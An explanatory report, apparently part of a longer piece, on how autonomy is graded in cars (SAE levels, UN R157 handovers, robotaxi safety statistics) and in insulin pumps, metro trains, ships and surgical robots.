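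Sensors may not detect the roadworks that far ahead. If they first detect the cones at 200 metres, the car would reach them in six and a half seconds at 110 km/h. To stop in time at the same braking rate, it would have to start braking within 2.7 seconds. So the car can't always stay at 110 km/h throughout a ten-second request. The system has to detect the problem earlier or slow down while it waits. Slowing steadily to 60 km/h over the ten seconds would cut the distance travelled from 306 metres to 236.

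Much of the world's law on this handover comes from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), written by UNECE, the UN body that oversees international vehicle rules. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds.

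Under the regulation, a handover goes as follows:

1. The system encounters a planned event, such as the motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry.
2. It issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over.
3. If the driver has been using the car's built-in screens for something else, such as a film, the system suspends them immediately.
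4. The system keeps driving. It also controls equipment that the driver will need, such as the wipers, the lights and the demister.
5. The driver takes over. If they don't, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is meant to reduce the danger to the people in the car and to other road users.

Sources usually give ten seconds as the shortest wait between the demand and this manoeuvre. A severe failure of the vehicle or the system can trigger the manoeuvre sooner. The driver can override the system at any time.

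During a transition demand, the system still has to handle every situation, including failures, and avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not prevent it. At 110 km/h, that applies to a stationary obstacle less than about 93 metres ahead. The system then has to perform an emergency manoeuvre, and waiting for the driver first would make no sense.

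UN Regulation 157 requires a system that stops the car if the driver doesn't respond, which J3016 allows but doesn't require. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane keeping systems approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving, so Regulation 157 may cover fewer new cars in future.

### What do people misread?

Each level describes a feature rather than a whole car, although people often speak of a "Level 3 car". The same car might have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Its driver could use all four on one trip and drive at Level 0 in between. The feature's level and the vehicle's level are effectively the same only when the vehicle is built to run without a driver for whole trips.

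The maker assigns the level according to how it designed the feature and what it tells users to do. SAE International states that no set of tests could establish the level. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver is still Level 4 if its maker is developing it to work without one. Similarly, a Level 5 system that gets stuck on one road remains Level 5.

A system that nearly always copes by itself would therefore still be Level 2 if its maker designed it for use with a supervising driver. That classification would be correct, but it would reveal little about how well the system drives. Capability and autonomy can differ in the same way in software agents.

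A higher level isn't necessarily safer or more advanced. Level 4 shuttles have run on enclosed tracks at airports for decades, but a Level 3 feature that handles rain and mixed traffic on an open road needs far more sophisticated technology. The level alone leaves out most of what a passenger would want to know, so SAE International wants people to name the domain as well, as in "Level 4 at low speed in one city centre".

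It also rejects fractions such as "Level 2.5", because the driver either has to watch the road or doesn't. The industry still seems to use in-between labels. Vezess reported that the UN rules on lane changes without the driver's approval led to the nickname "Level 2++" for systems that are legally still Level 2.

Emergency braking acts without approval, but it doesn't count towards a car's level because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Driving automation takes over some of that job for as long as it is on. A car with emergency braking but no driving automation is Level 0. From Level 3 upwards, braking for a child in the road is part of the system's driving.

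Route choice falls outside the levels because SAE International treats it as a strategic decision that belongs to the user, even if an app makes most of it. In a robotaxi fleet, software may choose the routes, the timing and where each empty car goes next without affecting the level.

The standard doesn't call any of these systems "autonomous", partly because some vehicles described that way depend on communication with outside entities. Another reason is that the word originally meant self-governing, while even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands.

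### Remote assistance and remote driving

A car with nobody at the wheel may still get help from a person in an office. In remote assistance, the person gives the system information or advice when it can't handle a situation, and the system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person does some or all of the driving in real time, for example by steering and braking over a wireless link.

Suppose a driverless taxi stops because there is a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still controls its own steering and speed, and it has to brake if a cyclist appears. At roadworks, an assistant might draw a path around the cones for the car to follow. A remote driver would steer the car around the cones and would also have to watch for cyclists.

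A delay in the connection matters much more for remote driving than for remote assistance. If the link drops while an assistant is examining the bag, the taxi waits, but a car being steered remotely needs another way to stop safely.

A system that needs a remote person to provide the fallback is Level 3, even if the car is empty. The 2021 edition was the first to allow a driverless Level 3 vehicle with a remote fallback-ready user. A Level 4 system may use remote assistance any number of times, provided that it can always reach a minimal risk condition without help.

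When someone in an office tells the taxi to drive over the bag, that person is giving a form of approval that the passenger may not know about. A Level 4 taxi that requests permission from an office ten times a day is at the same level as one that never does.

J3016 defines the remote assistant's role but sets no standard for how well anyone performs it. In August 2026, AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, published voluntary guidance on remote assistants' training, assessment, screen design and well-being at work.

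### Is Level 3 badly defined?

Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who had helped devise the older ten-level scale of automation, made the best-known case against Level 3 in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition, and analyses of options for improvement* (2019). The definition of Level 3 includes the expectation that the driver will respond appropriately to a request to take over. They objected that the driver may fail to do so, and that the definition doesn't specify what the system should do then. One remedy is to have the system act by itself when the driver can't.

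The standard's defenders can answer that it defines roles and doesn't predict behaviour. J3016 gives the example of a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control but still has the role of driver. The standard also allows makers to add a function that stops the car, and regulators to require one, as UN Regulation 157 does.

This is a fair defence of J3016 as a vocabulary, but it is less reassuring when the levels are used to describe a product, because a buyer can't tell from "Level 3" alone what the car will do if they don't wake up.

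Stopping in the lane when nobody responds also blurs the line between Levels 3 and 4. J3016 calls this failure mitigation in a Level 3 car, but a Level 4 car that stops in its lane may have reached a minimal risk condition. No one watching a single stop could tell which had happened, because the difference is whether the system was designed to deal with the situation without a person and can do so every time. That difference matters to the engineers and to a user deciding whether to sleep.

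### Should there be levels at all?

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe objected to the whole scheme in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020). They argued that numbered levels suggest steady progress towards a car that can do everything alone. This draws attention to the technology inside the vehicle and away from the roads, rules and people that make it work. For example, a robotaxi service could double its staff of remote assistants without changing its level.

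Much of J3016 reads like an answer to this objection. SAE International says the levels are nominal, meaning the numbers are labels and don't rank features by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. It acknowledges that the division of work between driver and system is separate from the conditions of use, and that the levels combine the two for simplicity. A proper description of a feature therefore has to give its conditions of use as well as its level.

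But the same document lists distinctions that provide for "a step-wise progression through the levels" among SAE's improvements on the German scheme. It also calls the top level "full" and the one below it "high", so readers have good reason to see the levels as a ladder. The defence works well for engineers who specify the domain every time, but much less well for advertisements and headlines, which usually give only the number.

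One strong practical argument for keeping the levels is that lawmakers and engineers in different countries already use them. The text of UN Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, classifies driver control assistance systems as Level 2 under J3016. Replacing the levels would mean changing laws, contracts and technical specifications, and people would probably have to learn both vocabularies for some years.

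Some alternatives describe what the person is free to do. The version in Kommersant keeps SAE's numbers but labels Level 1 "hands on", Level 2 "hands off", Level 3 "eyes off", Level 4 "mind off" and Level 5 "steering wheel optional". Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed dropping the numbers in 2023. Its categories are based on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road, with a final category for vehicles with no driver.

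These labels are easier to remember than the numbers, and "eyes off" marks the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 better. "Hands off" fits Level 2 less well, because many Level 2 features require the driver to hold the wheel, and the UN rules that Vezess described allow hands-free driving only on motorways. A driver who learned the levels from these labels could let go of the wheel when they should be holding it.

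Whether drivers must keep their eyes on the road is also an imperfect test. Even in an ordinary car, drivers look away briefly to read a sign or tune the radio, and under J3016, watching the road doesn't require staring at it continuously. Someone can look straight ahead without paying attention. And "eyes off" doesn't specify whether the person has to stay awake, which is the difference between Levels 3 and 4. A label for drivers might be clearer if it stated separately whether they may look away and whether they may sleep.

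## Which levels are on the road, and how safe have they proved?

In late 2026, nearly all the driving automation people can buy is Level 2, and driverless taxis are Level 4. Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away but must take over when asked, are rare, and European carmakers are withdrawing the few they sold.

| Level | On public roads in late 2026 | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving; hands-free motorway systems from Ford, General Motors and BMW; Mercedes's door-to-door system | More than 3.2 million Teslas in one US investigation alone |
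| 3 | A few Mercedes and BMW models, mainly in Germany; pilot cars in China | Very small |
| 4 | Waymo, Tesla and Zoox taxis in the US; several services in China | About 4,000 Waymo cars |

### Cars that drive under supervision

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, changes lanes and follows a route through a city, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. In 2026 it reached its first European country, the Netherlands, according to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*. BMW's motorway assistant for the iX3 works at up to 130 km/h and can change lanes by itself. Drivers can use it in several countries, including Germany, France and Italy.

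Mercedes now offers a similar product, MB.Drive Assist Pro, which is meant to drive the car from door to door. Langness (2026) tried it in San Francisco for *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*, and the driver still had to supervise.

### Why did Level 3 stall?

Mercedes had a Level 3 system first. Drive Pilot let American drivers take their eyes off the road, but only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that drivers paid $2,500 a year for it, on top of the price of the equipment. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class when it updated the car in 2026. The Level 2 replacement works on far more roads.

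BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its own in 2025. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) blames high costs, weak demand and slow regulation. Each country has to write the UN rules on Level 3 into its own law, and few have done so. Carmakers are also liable while a Level 3 system is driving. Mercedes says it will return to Level 3 with a better system in a few years.

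Asia has moved slowly in the other direction. Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021. China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, in December 2025, for trials on set roads in Chongqing and Beijing. According to S&P Global, China forbids hands-free driving even at Level 3.

### Taxis without drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. They completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

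Tesla began commercial rides in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on 3 September 2026. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit the same day. It is asking how Tesla established that the car meets federal safety standards, and whether Tesla treated some of them as not applicable (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA estimates there are 1,000 Cybercabs in the audit file, but a later file gives the same number for Cybercabs and Model Y taxis combined, so the estimate is rough.

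Amazon's Zoox launched its purpose-built vehicles in Las Vegas in 2025. In China, Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide run competing services.

### How often do Waymo's cars crash?

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

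The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a crash. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while people often don't report even serious dents to the police. So the researchers read the description of each robotaxi incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 crashes.

The comparison is then simple division:

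- Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles.
- Human drivers had 901,525 crashes in 221,992 million miles, or 4.06 per million miles.
- Dividing 1.28 by 4.06 gives 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.25 to 0.40, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

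The result depends on how the researchers sorted the incidents. Only 25 of the 64 were a definite "yes", and counting those alone would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate. Counting all 372 of its driverless crashes in the sample would give about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate for crashes reported to the police. That comparison would be unfair, since it would include Waymo's scraped bumpers but only those human crashes that someone thought worth reporting. The sorting also seems reasonable, because across all companies the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes marked "yes" and only 16% of those marked "no".

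Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 4% higher, based on two crashes.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a more recent comparison that covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It includes crashes regardless of fault and focuses on those that cause injuries or set off airbags, because people report these more reliably. The rates below are per million miles.

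| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo's percentages imply that the first row is based on only three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. A standard calculation for such small counts gives a range of 85% to 99% for the true reduction.

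These figures use the same method as Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the comparison covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types, with the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports reductions of 96% in intersection crashes and 85% in suspected serious injuries.

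### How strong are the objections?

One objection is that Waymo supplies the data. Waymo must report crashes by law, and anyone can check its crash figures against NHTSA's public records. But it publishes its mileage voluntarily, and overstating it would make the cars look safer.

Insurance claims offer a partial check, because people whose cars are hit have a reason to claim. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, when compared with people driving the newest cars, so Waymo's advantage does not come only from having newer cars.

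The choice of human benchmark is a more serious problem. Waymo's comparison and the insurers' comparison by Teoh and colleagues both find that Waymo's cars have 81–82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but Waymo uses a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the insurers use about 1.5. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without it, Waymo's human benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and its cars' advantage to 74%.

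Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. This matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The insurers' benchmark is about 1.3 because they counted the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's approach makes sense, since its taxis replace human drivers in the city centre. But it relies on more modelling, so Waymo's lead in San Francisco is harder to measure than its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes suggests.

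Both benchmarks are averages across drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That makes them the right comparison for estimating how a city's crash total would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary traffic. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want a stricter benchmark, which neither study provides.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raised two further objections to the insurers' study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the study period, and they often drive empty, so they carry fewer people who could be hurt. The researchers excluded motorways from the human data too, so the comparison is fair but does not cover motorway driving. Waymo later started motorway service, then paused it in May 2026 to improve how the cars handle roadworks.

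Empty cars do lower the injury rate. The car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, and only six of those 31 involved an injury or a possible one, compared with 15 of the other 33. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit unless the empty cars add to traffic. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California. As a rough test, attributing all 64 crashes to half the miles would double Waymo's crash rate to about 2.6 per million miles, still well below the human rate of 4.06.

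Neither study can show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Human drivers in the insurers' data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would still have about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have only about six in 271 million miles. Such small counts are even harder to interpret because a car can be involved in a fatal crash without causing it. *Data*, a report on the news site Tucson.com about Waymo in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him.

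These objections don't come close to cancelling Waymo's lead in ordinary and injury crashes, but they do limit it to one company, on city streets, in places without much snow. Other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's record would not have helped anyone predict the October 2023 crash in which a car from its then rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month.

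### Waymo's school-bus recall

Crash statistics also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. US drivers must wait for such a bus because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

Austin's school district then reviewed footage from its buses and counted 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one, a child had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Several happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software.

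In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, in this case new software that Waymo had already sent to the cars by 17 November. The district reported more violations after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

A software fault or its repair can affect every car in a fleet at once. Waymo's first repairs didn't fully stop its cars from illegally passing buses, and outsiders could establish this only because the buses had cameras. The illegal passes don't appear in Waymo's injury rates because nobody was injured.

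Regulators are considering a similar complaint about Tesla. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, supported by three links to video footage. The file lists no crashes, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

### What do remote staff do?

Remote assistants advise Waymo's cars but don't drive them. As Waymo described the process in 2024, a car sends a question, such as whether a road is closed, along with its camera views. The car can reject the assistant's answer or suggested path if it detects a danger.

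In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote human assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, and that roughly half of the assistants worked in the Philippines. That is about 43 cars per assistant, too many for them to supervise every car. They mostly respond when a car sends a request for help.

That arrangement can fail if many cars request human approval at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars reached many junctions where the traffic lights were out. They could treat these as four-way stops, but some requested confirmation from a person first. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for approval stood in the road and made the traffic worse. Waymo said afterwards that it would let its cars act more decisively in power cuts.

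It is hard to tell from NHTSA's crash records whether remote advice ever contributes to crashes, because they use one category for remote staff who steer the car and those who only advise it. Teoh and colleagues found that the records listed Cruise's driverless cars as having a remote operator and Waymo's as having none, although Waymo uses remote assistants too. The researchers want NHTSA to record the two roles separately.

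### What is known about Level 2 crashes?

There is no comparable evidence that Level 2 systems make driving safer. In 2024, IIHS and a sister institute examined systems from Nissan and BMW and found little sign that they prevented crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that the monotony of supervising a car wears down attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

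NHTSA has concentrated on Tesla. In October 2024 it began investigating FSD in fog, sun glare and dust after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. It has since widened the investigation to more than 3.2 million cars. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* describes evidence that the system can fail to detect poor camera visibility, or can warn the driver too late. In some cases FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. By March 2026 the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem and was reviewing six more, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026). The investigation has reached the stage that usually comes before a recall.

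In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into 2.88 million Teslas over traffic violations such as running red lights. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports 58 complaints and other reports, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The driver was supposed to prevent this, so both the software and the driver failed in each case.

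These counts don't give a crash rate, because they cover only the cases that reached NHTSA. Tesla publishes figures for the distance its cars travel between crashes with FSD on, and they look far better than the national average. But even if these figures are correct, they are hard to compare with ordinary driving.

Overall crash rates can make a driving system look safer than it is, because drivers choose where to switch it on and motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities, and that a system is exactly as safe as they are on both. If the system covers 90% of its miles on motorways, its overall rate is 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.5 for people who split their driving equally between the two. The system's rate is 48% lower only because it does more of its driving on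 motorways.

Separating the figures by type of road would fix that error, but others would remain. Teslas are newer than the average car, with better brakes and airbags. Drivers may switch the system off in heavy rain, so the riskiest miles count as human driving. A carmaker may also count only crashes that set off an airbag, while the police record many milder ones.

The driver's corrections are the hardest part to remove. Suppose that every 10,000 miles a system makes one mistake that would cause a crash, and the driver catches 99% of these mistakes. Together they would crash once every million miles, which is less often than the human drivers in the insurers' study. Without the driver, the same software would crash 100 times in that distance.

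## How is autonomy graded outside cars, from trains to insulin pumps?

Engineers graded automation decades before SAE numbered the levels for cars. Most later scales go back to a table in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank didn't think anyone could yet build a robot to do such work alone, so they set out the ways to hand over part of it. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not.

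### Ten levels for a single decision

The scale is best known in a condensed version from 2000. The last column is added here because it shows where control changes hands.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one | Nothing happens |
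| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The computer acts |

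Suppose an underwater robot finds a leaking pipe. At level 4 it suggests closing a particular valve, and the operator has to close it. At level 5 it closes the valve once the operator says yes. At level 6 it announces that it will close the valve in 30 seconds, and at level 7 it closes the valve and then tells the operator.

The ten levels measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 grade how far the computer narrows the choice, and levels 5 and 6 determine who makes the final decision. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in how much the person learns afterwards, so a level 7 robot and a level 10 robot might close the same valve at the same moment.

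Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, doubt that the order of the levels always holds, even at the bottom. The seemingly minor job of listing options gives whoever does it considerable power if the person has no other way to find out what the options are.

The original table's title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as closing one valve. At each level, the table listed the human's work in one column and the computer's in another. Later writers dropped the human column and applied the level numbers to whole systems. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

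### Grading four functions separately

Sheridan himself helped fix the scale in a model he published with Parasuraman and others in 2000, which applies it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A weather radar, for instance, gathers information with hardly any human help but doesn't make decisions. A remote-controlled arm may act very precisely, but a person makes all the decisions.

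A machine therefore gets four grades instead of one, and the designer can raise or lower each. This is useful for an automated insulin pump, whose grades change when its wearer sits down to eat.

### How does an insulin pump decide a dose?

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, within hours or days. Too much insulin can make someone pass out within hours.

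An automated insulin system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump that delivers insulin through a short tube, and software connecting the two. In Control-IQ, a widely used system from the US company Tandem, the sensor sends a reading every five minutes. The software predicts the glucose level half an hour ahead and adjusts the pump accordingly. These are its ordinary daytime rules, in milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood.

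| Predicted glucose | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops the background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the wearer's programmed rate |
| Above 160 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | May also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

For the correction, the software calculates how much insulin would bring glucose down to 110 and gives 60% of that. Suppose it predicts a level of 200, one unit lowers this wearer's glucose by 45, and no earlier insulin is still working. The full correction would be (200 − 110) ÷ 45, or 2 units, so the pump gives 1.2. The caution makes sense because nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. The only remedy for an overdose is to eat sugar or, in an emergency, have someone give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

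The wearer and their doctor approve these doses in advance, when they program the background rate and the other settings, rather than one by one. An approval request every five minutes would mean 288 requests a day, many while the wearer was asleep.

For meals, the wearer estimates the carbohydrate and enters it before eating, which is why engineers call such systems "hybrid". Injected insulin takes a while to start working and peaks an hour or more later, whereas bread can raise glucose within minutes, so a pump that waited for the sensor to detect the rise would always act too late. If one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, a lunch containing 60 grams needs 6 units. The pump shows the dose and waits for the wearer to confirm it.

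| Function | Between meals | At a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The sensor | The sensor, plus the wearer's estimate of the carbohydrate |
| Analysing it | The software predicts glucose | The software calculates a dose |
| Deciding | The software | The software proposes; the wearer accepts or changes the dose |
| Acting | The pump, without asking | The pump, after a yes |

On the ten-step scale, the pump is at about level 5 at lunch and level 7 or 8 an hour later, so no single level describes it all day.

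If the pump loses the sensor's signal for about 20 minutes, it goes back to the programmed background rate. If glucose is heading too low, it cuts the insulin and sounds an alert. This is roughly equivalent to a car pulling over, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working, so the user may still have to wake up and drink some juice.

### Does it work?

The main evidence for Control-IQ is a randomised trial by Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 112 people aged 14 and over to the automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. Since both groups had a pump and sensor, the comparison mostly isolates the effect of letting software adjust the dose.

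The main measure was time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180. It rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. The automated group also spent slightly less time below 70, so the gain didn't come simply from giving everyone more insulin.

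Neither group had severe low glucose. One person using the automated system, whose software can order a dose but can't ensure its delivery, developed ketoacidosis after the tubing set that carries insulin into the body failed.

Even with automation, the participants were out of range for nearly seven hours a day, and meals are one of the main reasons. Petrovski and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler way to account for meals with 34 adolescents using a rival pump, Medtronic's MiniMed 780G. One group counted carbohydrates precisely, while the other chose from a few preset meal sizes. Time in range was 80% with counting and 73% with presets. That is a meaningful drop, but many teenagers would probably accept it, and 73% is still good for their age group.

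A fully automatic system would not need to be told about meals. The Dutch company Inreda has had European approval since 2020 for one that delivers both insulin and glucagon, so it can raise glucose as well as lower it. In a year-long Dutch study of about 80 adults, van Bon and colleagues (2024) found that time in range rose from about 56% to 80%. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention participants received, but probably not most of it.

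Few people can get such a device. The systems in common use in 2026 are still hybrids, and no fully automatic one appears to have US clearance for type 1 diabetes. Several manufacturers are developing insulin-only versions. Some have started with type 2 diabetes. Many people with type 2 still make some insulin, so a late dose is less of a problem.

### Trains: who has to be on board?

Urban railways use five Grades of Automation, set out in the international standard IEC 62290. Each grade takes another duty away from the staff on the train.

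| Grade | Who drives between stations | What staff on board still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver, by sight | Everything |
| 1 | The driver, with equipment that can brake a speeding train | Driving, doors, emergencies |
| 2 | Software | A driver in the cab closes the doors, starts the train and watches the track |
| 3 | Software | An attendant looks after the doors and can take over in an emergency |
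| 4 | Software | Nothing; the train can run with no staff |

London's Victoria line has run at what is now called Grade 2 since it opened in 1968, ten years before Sheridan and Verplank's table. London's Docklands Light Railway runs at Grade 3, and the Copenhagen Metro runs at Grade 4.

A transit authority uses the grade to specify what it is buying and how many staff it will need. The grade also affects the stations. When nobody at the front of the train is watching the track, something else has to keep people off it or detect them there. Much of this extra safety equipment is outside the train, such as the platform doors that Grade 4 lines often have.

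The train grades work better than most autonomy scales because a metro train does one job on a closed track, and its duties hardly change from day to day. "Grade 4" means that no staff have to be on board, which is the issue the operator and the unions care about most. It doesn't indicate how long help will take to reach passengers in a stalled train.

### Ships: degrees that aren't a ladder

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, defined four degrees of autonomy when it began checking which of its treaties were written on the assumption that a ship has a crew.

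- **Degree one:** the crew runs the ship, with some automated processes and decision support.
- **Degree two:** people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers are on board and can take over.
- **Degree three:** people elsewhere control it, and there are no seafarers on board.
- **Degree four:** the ship's own system makes the decisions and determines the actions.

The only difference between degrees two and three is that a degree-three ship has no crew on board. The software doesn't have to make any more decisions. Someone in an office could steer a degree-three ship by joystick, which by J3016's reasoning would be remote driving and hardly automation at all. The IMO acknowledged this, describing the degrees as non-hierarchical and noting that a ship might operate at several of them on one voyage, for instance with a crew in harbour and by itself on the open sea.

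The degrees helped the IMO identify which rules would need to change. For example, a rule that requires a lookout on the bridge works at degree one but needs rewriting at degree three, regardless of what the software can do.

These numbered levels are less suitable for approving individual ships, and the IMO's new code for autonomous cargo ships requires more than a level. Under the drafts, the owner must describe how the ship will operate, the conditions it can handle and the safe state it will enter if something fails, similar to the domain and fallback in J3016. An IMO working group also agreed in 2023 that every such ship must have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene. Under the IMO's 2025 timetable, its safety committee was due to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, with a mandatory code taking effect in January 2032.

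### Surgical robots: who plans the operation?

The usual grades for surgical robots come from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) and look a lot like SAE's. At level 0 the robot only copies the surgeon's movements. At level 1 it also guides or limits them, for example by keeping a tool out of a forbidden area. At level 2 it carries out a task the surgeon has specified. For example, the surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews them under supervision.

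From level 3, the robot also does some of the planning. It proposes strategies, and the surgeon chooses or approves one. A level 4 robot makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises, and a level 5 robot would perform a whole operation alone.

At level 3, the surgeon approves a plan rather than each movement. Approving a plan for cutting bone means agreeing to many cuts at once, and the surgeon has to notice during the operation if the patient's leg has shifted.

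Few surgical robots cleared for use in the US have much autonomy. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified the 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023, placing 86% at level 1 and 6% at level 3. Research robots have gone further. In 2025, a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported a robot that clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without human help, though not in living animals.

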